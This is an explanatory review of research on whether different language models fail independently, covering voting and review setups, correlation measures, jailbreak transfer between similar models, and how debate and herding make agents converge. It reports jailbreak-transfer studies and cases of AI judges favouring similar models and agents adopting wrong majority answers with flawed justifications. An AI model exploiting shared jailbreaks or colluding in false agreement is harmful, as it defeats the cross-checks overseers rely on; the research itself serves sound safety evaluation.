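# Whether different AI models stay independent once they interact, and how to test it

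## What independence between models means and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes text in reply. Developers now often build systems from several agents, each of which is a model plus the software that lets it use tools, keep notes and exchange messages with other agents. The agents may all run the same model, or they may run different models, often from different companies. A system has model diversity only if the underlying models differ, so giving copies of one model different roles or instructions does not provide it.

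Developers combine models partly because different models are good at different tasks. *The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) reports that Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini each scored best on at least one of eleven optimisation tasks. Developers also combine models for reliability, using reasoning much older than AI. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research body Gradient Institute, gives the examples of several engineers inspecting a bridge and two pilots sharing a cockpit. But if the second engineer misses the same faults as the first, the second inspection adds cost and confidence without finding anything new.

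### Voting, review and backup

In a vote, several models answer the same question and the majority answer wins. Under the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, if each voter is right more often than wrong and the voters err independently, the majority becomes more accurate as the jury grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty. Three independent voters who each err on 20% of yes-or-no questions produce a wrong majority on 10.4% of them. If all three err on the same questions, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, as often as any one voter.

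A panel of models can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote sometimes missed the correct answer because the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

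In review, one model checks another's work, and the case goes to a person or a stricter procedure if the two disagree. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) calls the weakness of this setup false agreement, where both models accept the same false claim and so nobody checks further.

A backup model takes over when the first model breaks down or reports low confidence. Engineers call the low-confidence version a cascade. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives an exact limit on the accuracy of such systems. Let β be the share of queries that every model in the pool gets wrong. A system that returns one of its members' answers can be right on at most 1 − β of the queries, whatever method it uses to choose. The same limit applies to a router, which picks one model for each query.

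When agents back each other up, the benefit of a second model depends on how often it succeeds where the first one fails. But if five agents all have access to the same customer records, a leak by any one of them exposes the records, so what matters is how often at least one agent fails. For a given failure rate, this happens more often when the agents fail on different items.

### The terms

A test item is a single question or attack prompt. A model fails an item when it gives a wrong answer or, in a safety test, behaves unsafely.

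Two models are independent if one model's failure on an item does not change the probability that the other fails on it. Joint failure means that two or more models fail on the same item, though not necessarily in the same way. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) distinguishes how often both models are wrong when at least one is from how often their answers match when both are wrong. Whether wrong answers match matters much more in a vote, where wrong votes split over several options can still lose to the right one, than when both models have carried out a harmful request.

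Models' names are a poor guide to whether the models are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection between them, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training is meant to prevent. Jailbreak transfer occurs when a jailbreak that works on one model also works on another. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) uses roughly that definition, for prompts that an attacker has tuned against one model and then tries on a new one. Judging independence also requires a baseline, so transfer here means the rate at which model A's jailbreaks work on model B, compared with B's failure rate on all the prompts in the test. If 60% of the prompts that broke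 A also break B, but B breaks on 60% of all the prompts, then knowing that a prompt broke A doesn't help predict whether it will break B.

A model's context is all the input it has when it answers: instructions, documents, messages and its own earlier output. A first pass is a model's answer to a single item in a fresh context, before it has seen any other agent's output. Nearly every figure so far comes from first-pass tests.

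### The basic measures

The most direct measure compares model B's failure rate on all items, P(B fails), with its failure rate on the items model A failed, P(B fails | A fails). If the models fail independently, the two rates are equal. If the second is higher, A and B fail on the same items more often than they would by chance.

The phi coefficient puts the same comparison on a fixed scale. Let p_A and p_B be the two failure rates and p_AB the rate of joint failure. Then

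φ = (p_AB − p_A p_B) / √[p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)]

The product p_A p_B is the joint failure rate expected if the models were independent, so the numerator is the excess over chance. Phi is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that fail on exactly the same items. It is the Pearson correlation between the two models' results, with failures coded as 1 and successes as 0.

Phi can reach 1 only if the two models have equal failure rates. Gorbett and colleagues give the case of one model that errs on 10% of claims and another that errs on 5%. If their errors were independent, both would err on 0.5% of claims. The most they could both err on is 5%, when the weaker model repeats every error of the stronger one, and even then phi is only about 0.69. Joint failure can therefore be ten times as common as it would be under independence, with no change in either model's accuracy.

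For larger groups there is the effective number of independent voters, the number of fully independent voters that would carry as much information as the correlated group. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short derivation. Take n voters who each fail with probability p, and let r be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their average vote is

p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

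whereas m independent voters would give p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m yields

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The group is equivalent to n independent voters when r is 0 and to one voter when r is 1. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/r, so a panel of any size with a correlation of 0.4 counts as at most 2.5 independent voters.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer for each item was the majority label of 100 human annotators. The average phi was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, compared with about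 94% in a simulation with the same individual error patterns but independent votes.

A panel with a low effective number of votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for shop products, ran 21 judge configurations and found them worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed each of its members. The formula describes how much the average of the votes fluctuates. It also assumes that every pair of judges is about equally correlated, which was not quite true in SynthAVE, where errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

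Chen proves that, for three or more models, pairwise figures cannot determine β, the rate at which all the models fail together. Suppose models A, B and C each fail on half of the items, and the items fall into four equally common kinds. In one version, the four kinds are items where all three models fail, only A fails, only B fails, or only C fails. In the other, they are items where no model fails, A and B fail, A and C fail, or B and C fail. Every pair has a correlation of exactly zero in both versions, yet all three models fail together on a quarter of the items in the first version and on none in the second. In Chen's own data, all 67 models missed the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%.

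### Safer models, more joint failure

In a hypothetical example, testers give two models the same set of jailbreaks before and after the models interact. Before the interaction, each model fails on 20% of the jailbreaks, and both fail on 6%. Afterwards, each fails on 15%, and both fail on 12%.

| | Before interaction | After interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of each model | 20% | 15% |
| Joint failure expected under independence | 4% | 2.25% |
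| Actual joint failure | 6% | 12% |
| P(B fails given A fails) | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Phi | 0.125 | about 0.76 |
| Effective number of independent voters | 1.78 | 1.13 |
| At least one model fails | 34% | 18% |

Each conditional probability is the joint failure rate divided by A's failure rate, which gives 0.06/0.20 = 0.30 in the first case and 0.12/0.15 = 0.80 in the second. Phi is (0.06 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.125 in the first case and (0.12 − 0.0225)/0.1275 ≈ 0.76 in the second.

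Each model has become safer, so a report on either one alone would record an improvement, but the two now fail together twice as often. Whether the pair is better or worse overall depends on its use. It is worse for anyone relying on B to behave safely when A fails, because B did so on 70% of A's failures before the interaction and does so on only 20% afterwards. For the five agents with the customer records, where a single failure does the harm, the same change would be an improvement, because the share of items on which at least one of the two models fails has dropped from 34% to 18%.

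Average failure, joint failure and correlation are thus three separate quantities. Rearranging the formula for phi shows how they fit together:

joint failure = p_A p_B + φ √[p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)]

In the example, the first term shrank from 4% to 2.25%, while the second grew from 2% to 9.75%. But a rise in correlation does not prove that a system has become more dangerous. If each model's failure rate had fallen to 5%, with both failing on 4% of items, phi would have risen to about 0.79, yet joint failure would have fallen from 6% to 4%.

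Measurements show the same separation. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, reading each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one reading method, the error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted barely differed, at 9.8% and 8.9%. With another method, the correlation was again lower across families, but the share was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% within families. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models for *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* and found that how often a model breaks and which prompts break it have partly different causes. The choice of training data accounted for 49% of the variation in how often models broke but had little effect on which prompts broke them.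 The correlation between two models from separate training runs was 0.811 when the runs used the same data and 0.779 when they did not.

(Real tests estimate all of these figures from a limited number of items and from models whose answers vary between runs, which calls for error bars and some care about repeated sampling.)

### Fixed weights, changing contexts

A model's answer depends on both its context and its weights, which are the numbers set by training. The weights normally stay fixed throughout a deployment, but the context changes, so independence between models can change too. One round of first-pass testing is therefore not enough, because it covers only fresh contexts, which working agents almost never have.

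Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked a model a question, had it debate or read, and then asked the question again. They write the change as p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c), where p is the probability of answer y to question x, first with an empty context and then with accumulated context c. After ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety queries, GPT-5's stated position had shifted in 54.7% of cases. Grok 4 shifted on 27.2% of political questions after reading texts from the opposing side. These are models from 2025, and the safety queries were ones that one model had accepted and the other refused, which left a lot of room for positions to shift. Still, the results show that a model's weights alone do not determine its answer. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based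 Multi-Agent Systems*, conclude that tests with individual prompts cannot show how agents behave after several rounds of interaction.

Interaction can change each model's answers without changing the correlation between them. The correlation changes if the models start, or stop, making errors on the same items, which is most likely to happen when their contexts become more alike. Suppose two different models both refuse at first to use an unsafe software routine, then both use it after reading a project document that lists it as approved. Neither model's weights have changed, and neither has sent the other a message. Conversation can have the same effect more gradually, because each agent's output becomes part of the other's context. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that when copies of one model debate, their contexts grow more similar each round, so their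 answers become more correlated and the effective number of voters shrinks. Different models might still respond differently to the same text, so extending this argument to mixed systems requires evidence.

A test can also understate independence. On a first pass, every model is given the same item and no other context, so their contexts are nearly identical. An agent that has spent a week working on contract files and another that has spent it on source code may be less correlated at work than they were in the test. The relevant measure for a running system is deployment-time independence, meaning independence measured with the contexts that agents have while working.

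Researchers disagree about how far models' independence after they interact departs from the first-pass figure. Some think testing models in isolation is enough, because shared failures come mainly from the models themselves. In support of this view, Tieman and Markou used 38 models' separate responses to unrelated prompts to predict which models would share wrong answers. Others think conversation erodes independence. Batra, Thukral and colleagues, in *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), found that three copies of a model were worth little more than one voter after debating. A third view is that common causes matter more than conversation, since a hard question or a wrong document can make several agents fail whether or not they communicate. Others hold that the way agents are deployed can keep them independent, for instance by having them commit to their answers before reading one another's. *Redundancy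 Is Not Independence* (2026) recommends this for evaluations.

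## The view that independence belongs to the models and can be measured in isolation

A model's weights store what it learned in training, including its mistakes, and they do not change when the model interacts with other models. Two models that learned similar things in similar ways should therefore tend to fail on the same items in any setting. On this view, independence is a lasting relation between two models, and a tester can measure it by giving both models the same questions separately.

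The view is appealing because it would reduce the amount of testing needed. A pool of 38 models contains 703 pairs and 501,942 possible teams of five. If independence belongs to the models, 38 separate test runs are enough to compare all of those teams, but if it depends on what the agents have been reading and telling each other, researchers have to test each team while its members interact.

If two models' failures overlap because of the models themselves, as this view holds, then comparing them on one kind of task should predict how often they fail together on a quite different kind. If the overlap came mostly from what was in their contexts, the comparison would not carry over to the other kind of task.

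### Predicting shared errors from unrelated text

Tieman and Markou tested this prediction in September 2026. They wanted to know how differently two models produce text, apart from any difference in meaning, and whether that difference predicts which models give the same wrong answers.

In the first part of the study, 38 models from 20 providers each answered 100 open-ended chat prompts 50 times, which gave about 190,000 responses. The prompts were unrelated to the benchmarks (standard sets of questions with known answers) used later.

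The next step was to measure the distance between two models' responses by compression. A compression program shortens a text by exploiting patterns in it. If two texts follow the same patterns, those in the first also help to shorten the second, so the two compress better together than apart. For responses x and y, let C be the compressed length in bytes and xy the two responses joined end to end. Then

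distance = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose two responses compress to 400 bytes each alone and to 680 bytes together. The second response adds 280 bytes, so the distance is 280/400 = 0.7. If it were an exact copy of the first, it would add almost nothing, and the distance would be close to 0. The idea comes from algorithmic information theory, which defines the distance between two texts by the length of the shortest program that turns one into the other. No general method can compute that length, so compression approximates it.

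Compression distance also reflects things that have little to do with how a model composes its text, such as how long its replies are and which characters it uses most. To remove these, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every response 20 times. Shuffling keeps the length and the characters but destroys the order. They computed the same distances on the shuffled text and, for each prompt, fitted a straight line across all 703 pairs of models:

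real distance = a + b × shuffled distance + remainder

The pair's score, called inferred generative-process diversity (process diversity, for short), is the average of the remainder over the 100 prompts. A positive score means that the two models' responses differ more in order and structure than their lengths and characters would predict. The correction can distinguish pairs with similar raw distances. Two pairs had raw distances of 0.675 and 0.678 but scores of −0.047 and +0.013, respectively.

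Tieman and Markou then measured how often models made the same errors. The models answered questions from ten benchmarks, including graduate-level science and competition mathematics, and answered each question five times. For every pair of models, Tieman and Markou compared each of one model's answers to a question with each of the other's. Of the comparisons with at least one wrong answer, they calculated the share in which both models had given the same wrong answer. They corrected this share for chance, using the two models' error rates and the rate at which the other 36 models' wrong answers coincided. This correction keeps a wrong answer that all the models tend to give from counting as a special link between the two.

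Pairs of models with more process diversity shared fewer wrong answers. The mean correlation across the ten benchmarks was −0.216 (95% confidence interval −0.309 to −0.122), and the correlation was negative on every one. This is a partial rank correlation, which compares how the pairs rank on the two measures while holding fixed the models' average accuracy, the gap between their accuracies, and how much their chat responses differed in meaning. Difference in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors when process diversity and accuracy were held fixed.

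This is good evidence that independence belongs to the models. The diversity score partly predicted which models would be wrong together, even though the models never interacted and the score used no benchmark questions or answers.

But it is a weak predictor. A correlation of −0.216 accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in rank that remains after the controls. The correlation also ranged from −0.031 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that most of these models solve, to −0.452 on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set. The result depends on the method too. When Tieman and Markou used two stronger programs to compare the responses' meanings, the mean correlation shrank to −0.128 and −0.106. When they replaced their compressor with gzip, it shrank to −0.070, and the interval included zero. Combining gzip with either of the stronger programs made it slightly positive.

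The shuffling step matters even more, because without it the relationship reverses. With accuracy held fixed, pairs with a larger raw compression distance shared slightly more wrong answers, and only a larger remainder went with fewer of them. Tieman and Markou suggest that character counts mostly reflect vocabulary and formatting habits that have no bearing on how a model solves problems. That may well be right, but repeating the test on new models would make it more convincing.

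A second version of the analysis is more robust and bears more directly on whether independence is a relation between two models. Some models are unlike all the others, and some make more errors than most, so a correlation across pairs could arise from the traits of single models. Tieman and Markou therefore subtracted each model's typical distance to the others and its typical level of shared errors, which left what was specific to each pair. The correlation strengthened to −0.257 and stayed about the same with the stronger meaning programs and with every compressor they tried.

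### Choosing a panel by its diversity

It is hard to tell from a correlation between rankings what a developer would gain by choosing models for process diversity, so Tieman and Markou scored all 501,942 possible panels of five models for it, using the chat responses alone. They then compared the 200 most diverse panels with panels whose members were about equally accurate. A panel answered a question only if at least three of its members agreed.

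Under this majority vote, the diverse panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for the matched panels, a reduction of about one in ten. Overall, their number of correct answers was slightly higher. The diverse panels gave fewer wrong answers on every benchmark. The reduction was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, but there they also gave 1.2 fewer correct answers per 100 because they left more questions unanswered.

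| Correct answers per 100 questions | 200 most diverse panels | Panels matched on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average member alone | 65.5 | 65.4 |
| Majority vote (at least three of five agree) | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Most common answer wins | 78.1 | 76.8 |
| Best member alone | 84.7 | 84.4 |

Both kinds of vote beat the average member but fell well short of the best one, as the vote on Colombian law did. A developer who only wanted to maximize correct answers would have done better to use the best of the five models alone. Diversity helps someone who has already decided to use a vote, perhaps because they don't know in advance which model will be best for the task.

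The benefit also depends on the voting rule. When four of the five members had to agree, the diverse panels answered fewer questions and were no more reliable on those they did answer. Three members can outvote two that share an error when three votes are enough, but when four are needed, the same disagreement mostly leads to no answer.

### Jailbreaks between similar models

Two models that make the same mistakes in chemistry or mathematics may not share safety failures. Companies add much of a model's safety training late, each in its own way, so the two models might still refuse different requests. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether models that are more similar in general are also vulnerable to more of the same jailbreaks.

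They used 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The models ranged from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered 10,329 attack prompts from an existing test set, ten times per prompt, and another model scored each response from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful). A prompt's strength against a model is the average of its ten scores. When a prompt was transferred to another model, it counted as successful if at least one of that model's ten responses scored 0.5 or higher.

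The measure of similarity involved no attack prompts. Angell and his co-authors gave each model 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its internal representation of each one, meaning the list of numbers that the model has computed by a point about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For each instruction they found the 100 others whose representations lay closest, and linked it to them. Two models are similar if they produce many of the same links:

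similarity = links present in both models / links present in at least one of them

If two models both represent an instruction about baking bread and one about brewing beer as near neighbours, that counts towards their similarity. The measure depends only on which instructions are neighbours, so it can compare models of different sizes and designs. Using harmless instructions keeps the measure separate from the refusal mechanisms that sensitive requests trigger.

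Angell and colleagues scored transfer from model A to model B by checking whether a prompt's strength against A predicted its success against B. The transfer score is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded against B had been stronger against A than a randomly chosen prompt that failed against B (statisticians call this the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC). A score of 0.5 means that strength against A does not predict success against B, and a score of 1 means that it perfectly separates the prompts that succeeded against B from those that failed. Because the score compares prompts given to the same model B, a high overall success rate against B does not by itself raise it, so 0.5 remains the baseline. For each pair of models, they averaged the scores in the two directions.

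Highly similar model pairs never showed weak transfer, but some pairs with low similarity also showed strong transfer. The relation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, where transfer rose fairly steadily with similarity.

This result gives developers good reason to expect that the same jailbreaks will work on two highly similar models, so one makes a poor backup for the other. Dissimilar models may still be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, possibly because some attack prompts work well against almost any model, which would raise transfer scores regardless of similarity. The study covers only three families of models, all from 2025 or earlier.

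There is some evidence that similarity between models causes jailbreaks to transfer. When Angell and colleagues used further training to make three pairs of models more alike, jailbreaks transferred between them more successfully. This fits well with the idea that overlap in safety failures is built into the models, because training changes the weights and conversation does not. However, every prompt in the study was a single message in a fresh context, so the study did not measure whether conversation can have a similar effect.

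### How much independence separate tests find

If independence is a property of models, they have less of it on multiple-choice tests than the number of companies and model names would suggest.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* covers 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face and 71 on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford University. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the models agreed on 42% of shared errors, compared with 12.7% for random choice. Every pair on that leaderboard agreed more often than expected by chance.

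Models agreed more when they came from the same company, but also when they were more accurate. On Helm, a shared company added about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added more than 5. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company added nearly 7 points and a shared architecture nearly 8, while accuracy added between 1 and 2. The link with accuracy remained in both cases after the researchers controlled for company. A developer who picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less independence, though more accuracy, than one who picks weaker models.

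In the same study's hiring simulation, twenty employers each use a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants, and each interviews the top quarter. If the rankings were unrelated, an applicant would have about a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of getting no interviews. With real models, about 20% of applicants get none. Some of them may be poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap. But an applicant whom one model wrongly ranks low is far less likely to get an interview from any of the other nineteen employers than if the rankings were unrelated.

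Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so comparisons like these should adjust for accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that does this, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which is calculated in three steps.

The first is the observed agreement. A language model gives each option a probability, so for each question one can multiply the probabilities that the two models give to an option and add up the products over all the options:

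observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(option) × p₂(option)

This is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities.

The second step is the agreement to expect from two independent models of the same accuracy. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and let k be the number of options in a question. Then

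chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

The first term covers agreement on the right answer, and the second covers agreement on a wrong one, assuming wrong answers are spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong options.

The third step expresses the excess as a share of the most that it could be:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

CAPA is 0 if the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would, positive if they agree more, and negative if they agree less. For example, two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, and always put all their probability on one option, have a chance agreement of 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If both are right on 70% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on another 6%, their observed agreement is 0.76, and CAPA is (0.76 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about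 0.31.

Unlike phi, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, so CAPA is better for measuring votes and phi is better for jailbreaks. This form of CAPA also requires a fixed list of options, which conversations and working agents do not provide.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models, which they sorted into five groups by accuracy. Within each group, they compared only models from different developers. CAPA rose with accuracy, so the more capable models made more similar mistakes. It rose only slightly on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. The models all date from early 2025 or before. If the trend has continued, today's strongest models make even more similar mistakes.

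Both CAPA and the simple comparison with random choice probably overstate dependence, since wrong options are rarely equally likely to be chosen. Tieman and Markou found that two different models gave the same wrong answer up to 3.2 times as often as they would if wrong answers were spread evenly across the options. Their measure, which takes the rate of matching wrong answers from the data, gave lower figures than CAPA for the same pairs. The two measures still ranked the pairs almost identically. An analyst can therefore be fairly sure which pairs are more alike, but much less sure how far any pair is from independence.

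Models also make similar errors outside multiple-choice tests, when they forecast real events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) separately asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error is its probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and those of the other two pairs had correlations of 0.75 and 0.74. All three models tended to overestimate the chance of a "yes". Some of the answers may have been in the training data, but the average correlation only rose from 0.77 to 0.78 when Spiro left out the 154 questions most suspected of this.

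The formula for the effective number of independent voters gives about 1.2 for three forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of 0.77. This understates the models' independence, because part of the correlation comes from measuring all three errors on a question against the same outcome. Forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no sources or methods. The 0.77 still looks high next to the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical among human forecasters, but those figures come from other questions and other people.

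If anything, this evidence supports the idea that shared failures come from the models, since the overlap was there before any model had read another's output. But it counts against the hope, which often accompanies that idea, that a developer can obtain independence by buying models from different companies. Tieman and Markou sorted their pairs into five groups by process diversity. Even the most diverse group shared more wrong answers than chance would predict, though it was only about half as far above chance as the least diverse group. They suggest that their correlation is modest partly because today's models offer so little diversity.

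### From separate tests to working agents

In one experiment, similarity measured in isolation did predict how models judged other models' answers, which is a limited form of interaction. Goel and colleagues first used separate multiple-choice tests to measure how similar nine models were to the models they would judge. The nine then marked those models' free-text answers without being given the correct ones. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. In one case, a judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model right on 71% of the questions and a larger Llama model right on 67%, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

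But a judge only reads a single answer and gives a verdict, whereas agents that work together reply to each other and continue their own work under the influence of what they have read. Tieman and Markou's case rests on the move from chat prompts to benchmark questions, which is also a smaller change than it may seem, because it gives both models a new task without showing either one the other's output.

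If interaction raises the overlap in failures by about the same amount for every pair of models, the figures from separate tests would be too low, but the ranking of pairs would stay the same and a developer could still use it to choose a team. If interaction instead has most effect on the pairs that start out furthest apart, because they have the most room to converge, the advantage of a diverse team could shrink or vanish during the work. Tieman and Markou's data cannot separate these cases because their models answered every question alone. They leave whether the association holds in multi-agent systems as a hypothesis for future work. They point out that the code and messages that agents write in such systems come back to them as input, so any biases the models share can build up.

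## The view that conversation between agents erodes independence

On the opposing view, agents start to lose their independence with the first message they exchange, because each agent's next answer then depends partly on what the others wrote. If three agents agree after a discussion, each may have reached the answer on its own, or two may have adopted it from the third. Batra and colleagues therefore hold that agreement after a debate is not independent confirmation, and *Redundancy Is Not Independence* treats the loss of independence as a safety failure in its own right.

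Liu and colleagues use a simple model of debate in which agents can become more correlated without becoming less accurate. Each agent assigns a weight to every possible answer, and its chance of choosing an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent raises the weights of its own answer and the answers it has just read.

Suppose three agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. Each agent answers once, and every agent then adds 1 to the weight of an answer each time it was given. On average 1.8 of the three answers are right, so the expected chance of a right answer in the next round is (3 + 1.8)/8, which is still 60%. But if all three are wrong, every agent's chance of being right drops to 3/8, and if all three are right, it rises to 6/8. The agents move together because they all add the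 same three answers. Each still fails 40% of the time on average, but the chance that two given agents both fail rises from 16% to 17.1% after one round. If each answer adds 5 to the weight instead of 1, that chance rises to 20.5%.

Real agents can do more than count answers. In the model, an agent that can tell good reasoning from bad puts extra weight on the right answer, and debate then raises accuracy. Liu and colleagues show that this gain shrinks with each round. They also expect correlation to grow, though they do not prove it. Together, these two effects would explain why accuracy often peaks early in a debate.

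### How agents come to agree

Agents lose independence most directly when they copy a complete solution. Ann and colleagues had three models propose solutions separately, then had another model call combine the best ideas from all three. On five of seven tasks, it copied the best-scoring proposal at least 80% of the time. One of these tasks, the Erdős overlap problem, asks for a function that overlaps as little as possible with shifted copies of itself. In one run, Claude proposed a structured pattern and GPT-4o proposed a constant function. The constant scored better, and the combining model adopted it and gave an incorrect mathematical justification. Copying the best available solution is often sensible, but it leaves the team with one approach instead of several.

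An agent can also keep working on its own answer while staying close to the first one it saw. Ann and colleagues think this is the main effect of exchanging full solutions. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in groups of agents that discussed research topics and wrote proposals. In groups with a leader, the other agents' contributions had an average similarity in meaning of 0.63 to the leader's opening, where 1 is the maximum. In groups of equals, the similarity to the first speaker's opening was 0.44. Part of the gap may come from agents following the leader's instructions about what to work on.

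Agents often settle on a new answer as soon as they read their peers' responses. Batra and colleagues showed this by forcing agents to answer before they wrote any reasoning. When agents changed their answers during a debate, the forced answer matched the eventual one in 48.5% to 65.4% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 12.6% to 35.4% when agents changed their answers without seeing anyone else's. Much of the reasoning that an agent writes in a debate may therefore support a choice it has already made. The peers' reasoning still matters, and in one of the three models it moved the agent's preference about twice as far as the bare answer did.

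A third way agents can lose independence is by yielding to a majority. Batra and colleagues found that when three agents began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, they settled on the majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. The majority's answer would win two-thirds of the time even if each agent's opening answer were equally likely to win, and for one of the models the confidence interval reaches down to 67%. Debate had a clearer effect on how often agents became unanimous, which happened 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as with private revision. When the opening majority was wrong, two of the models ended unanimous on that wrong answer in 76% of debates, compared with 54% and 43% without communication.

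(Agents don't defer to everything they read. The same text had more influence when Batra and colleagues labelled it as the agent's own earlier answer than when they labelled it as a peer's. An agent can also yield outwardly but retain its original premise.)

### Cascades

In a cascade, early choices influence later ones, which then add to the apparent support for the early choices. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 13 models by adapting Music Lab, a well-known experiment on people. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. In some populations, the agents also saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. These counts could influence both which songs an agent picked and which of those it recommended.

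For each model, Hashemi and colleagues ran one population of 1,440 agents without counts and sixteen populations of 720 agents with them. In eight of the sixteen, they also listed the songs in order of popularity. Without counts, two random halves of a population recommended almost the same songs in the same proportions. With counts, populations that started under identical conditions ended up with different favourites. The first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the population without counts did. This held for all 13 models when the list was in order of popularity and for 12 when the order was random.

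A developer who tested these agents separately would have found stable preferences, but could not have used them to predict which songs would win once the agents could see the counts. This strongly supports the view that isolated tests miss something. It also shows that a cascade needs little communication, since the agents saw only numbers and exchanged no arguments.

People herd too, but in 15 of the 16 human groups in the original experiment, popularity moved closer to the songs' independent appeal in the second half. In the populations of models, it moved closer in some and further away in others, and with the ordered list it hardly moved on average. The comparison is loose because people heard and downloaded real songs, whereas the models read lyrics.

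More capable models herded less. When the songs were listed in order of popularity, the rank correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its distance from independent judgment was −0.85. GPT-5 was close to the human level, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far. Today's strongest models may therefore be less prone to this kind of cascade, at least on a simple task. Every population consisted of copies of one model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixture of models would resist the influence of early choices.

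### Debates between copies of one model

Agents in a debate have more time to think than agents that answer once, and a second or third attempt can change an answer without any help from peers. Batra and colleagues therefore used a reflection control, in which agents revise their answers as many times as in the debate but never see one another's. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* uses a similar control, a solo run over the same number of rounds. The difference in results between the debate and the control is the effect of the conversation.

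Batra and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, three small open-weight models, on questions about knowledge, values and safety. Three agents took part in each debate. The main debates lasted three rounds, and a longer series on 600 questions lasted twelve. Batra and colleagues measured the correlation between the agents' results, scored as right or wrong, and converted it into an effective number of independent voters. For three voters, the formula can be turned round to recover the correlation:

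r = (3 / effective number − 1) / 2

An effective number of 1.02 thus corresponds to a correlation of (2.94 − 1)/2, or 0.97.

| | Debate | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Effective voters after 12 rounds, questions with initial disagreement | 1.02 to 1.07 | 1.70 to 2.10 |
| Corresponding correlation | 0.90 to 0.97 | 0.21 to 0.38 |
| Effective voters after 3 rounds, all questions with a reference answer | 1.07 | 1.27 to 1.62 |
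| Corresponding correlation | 0.90 | 0.43 to 0.68 |
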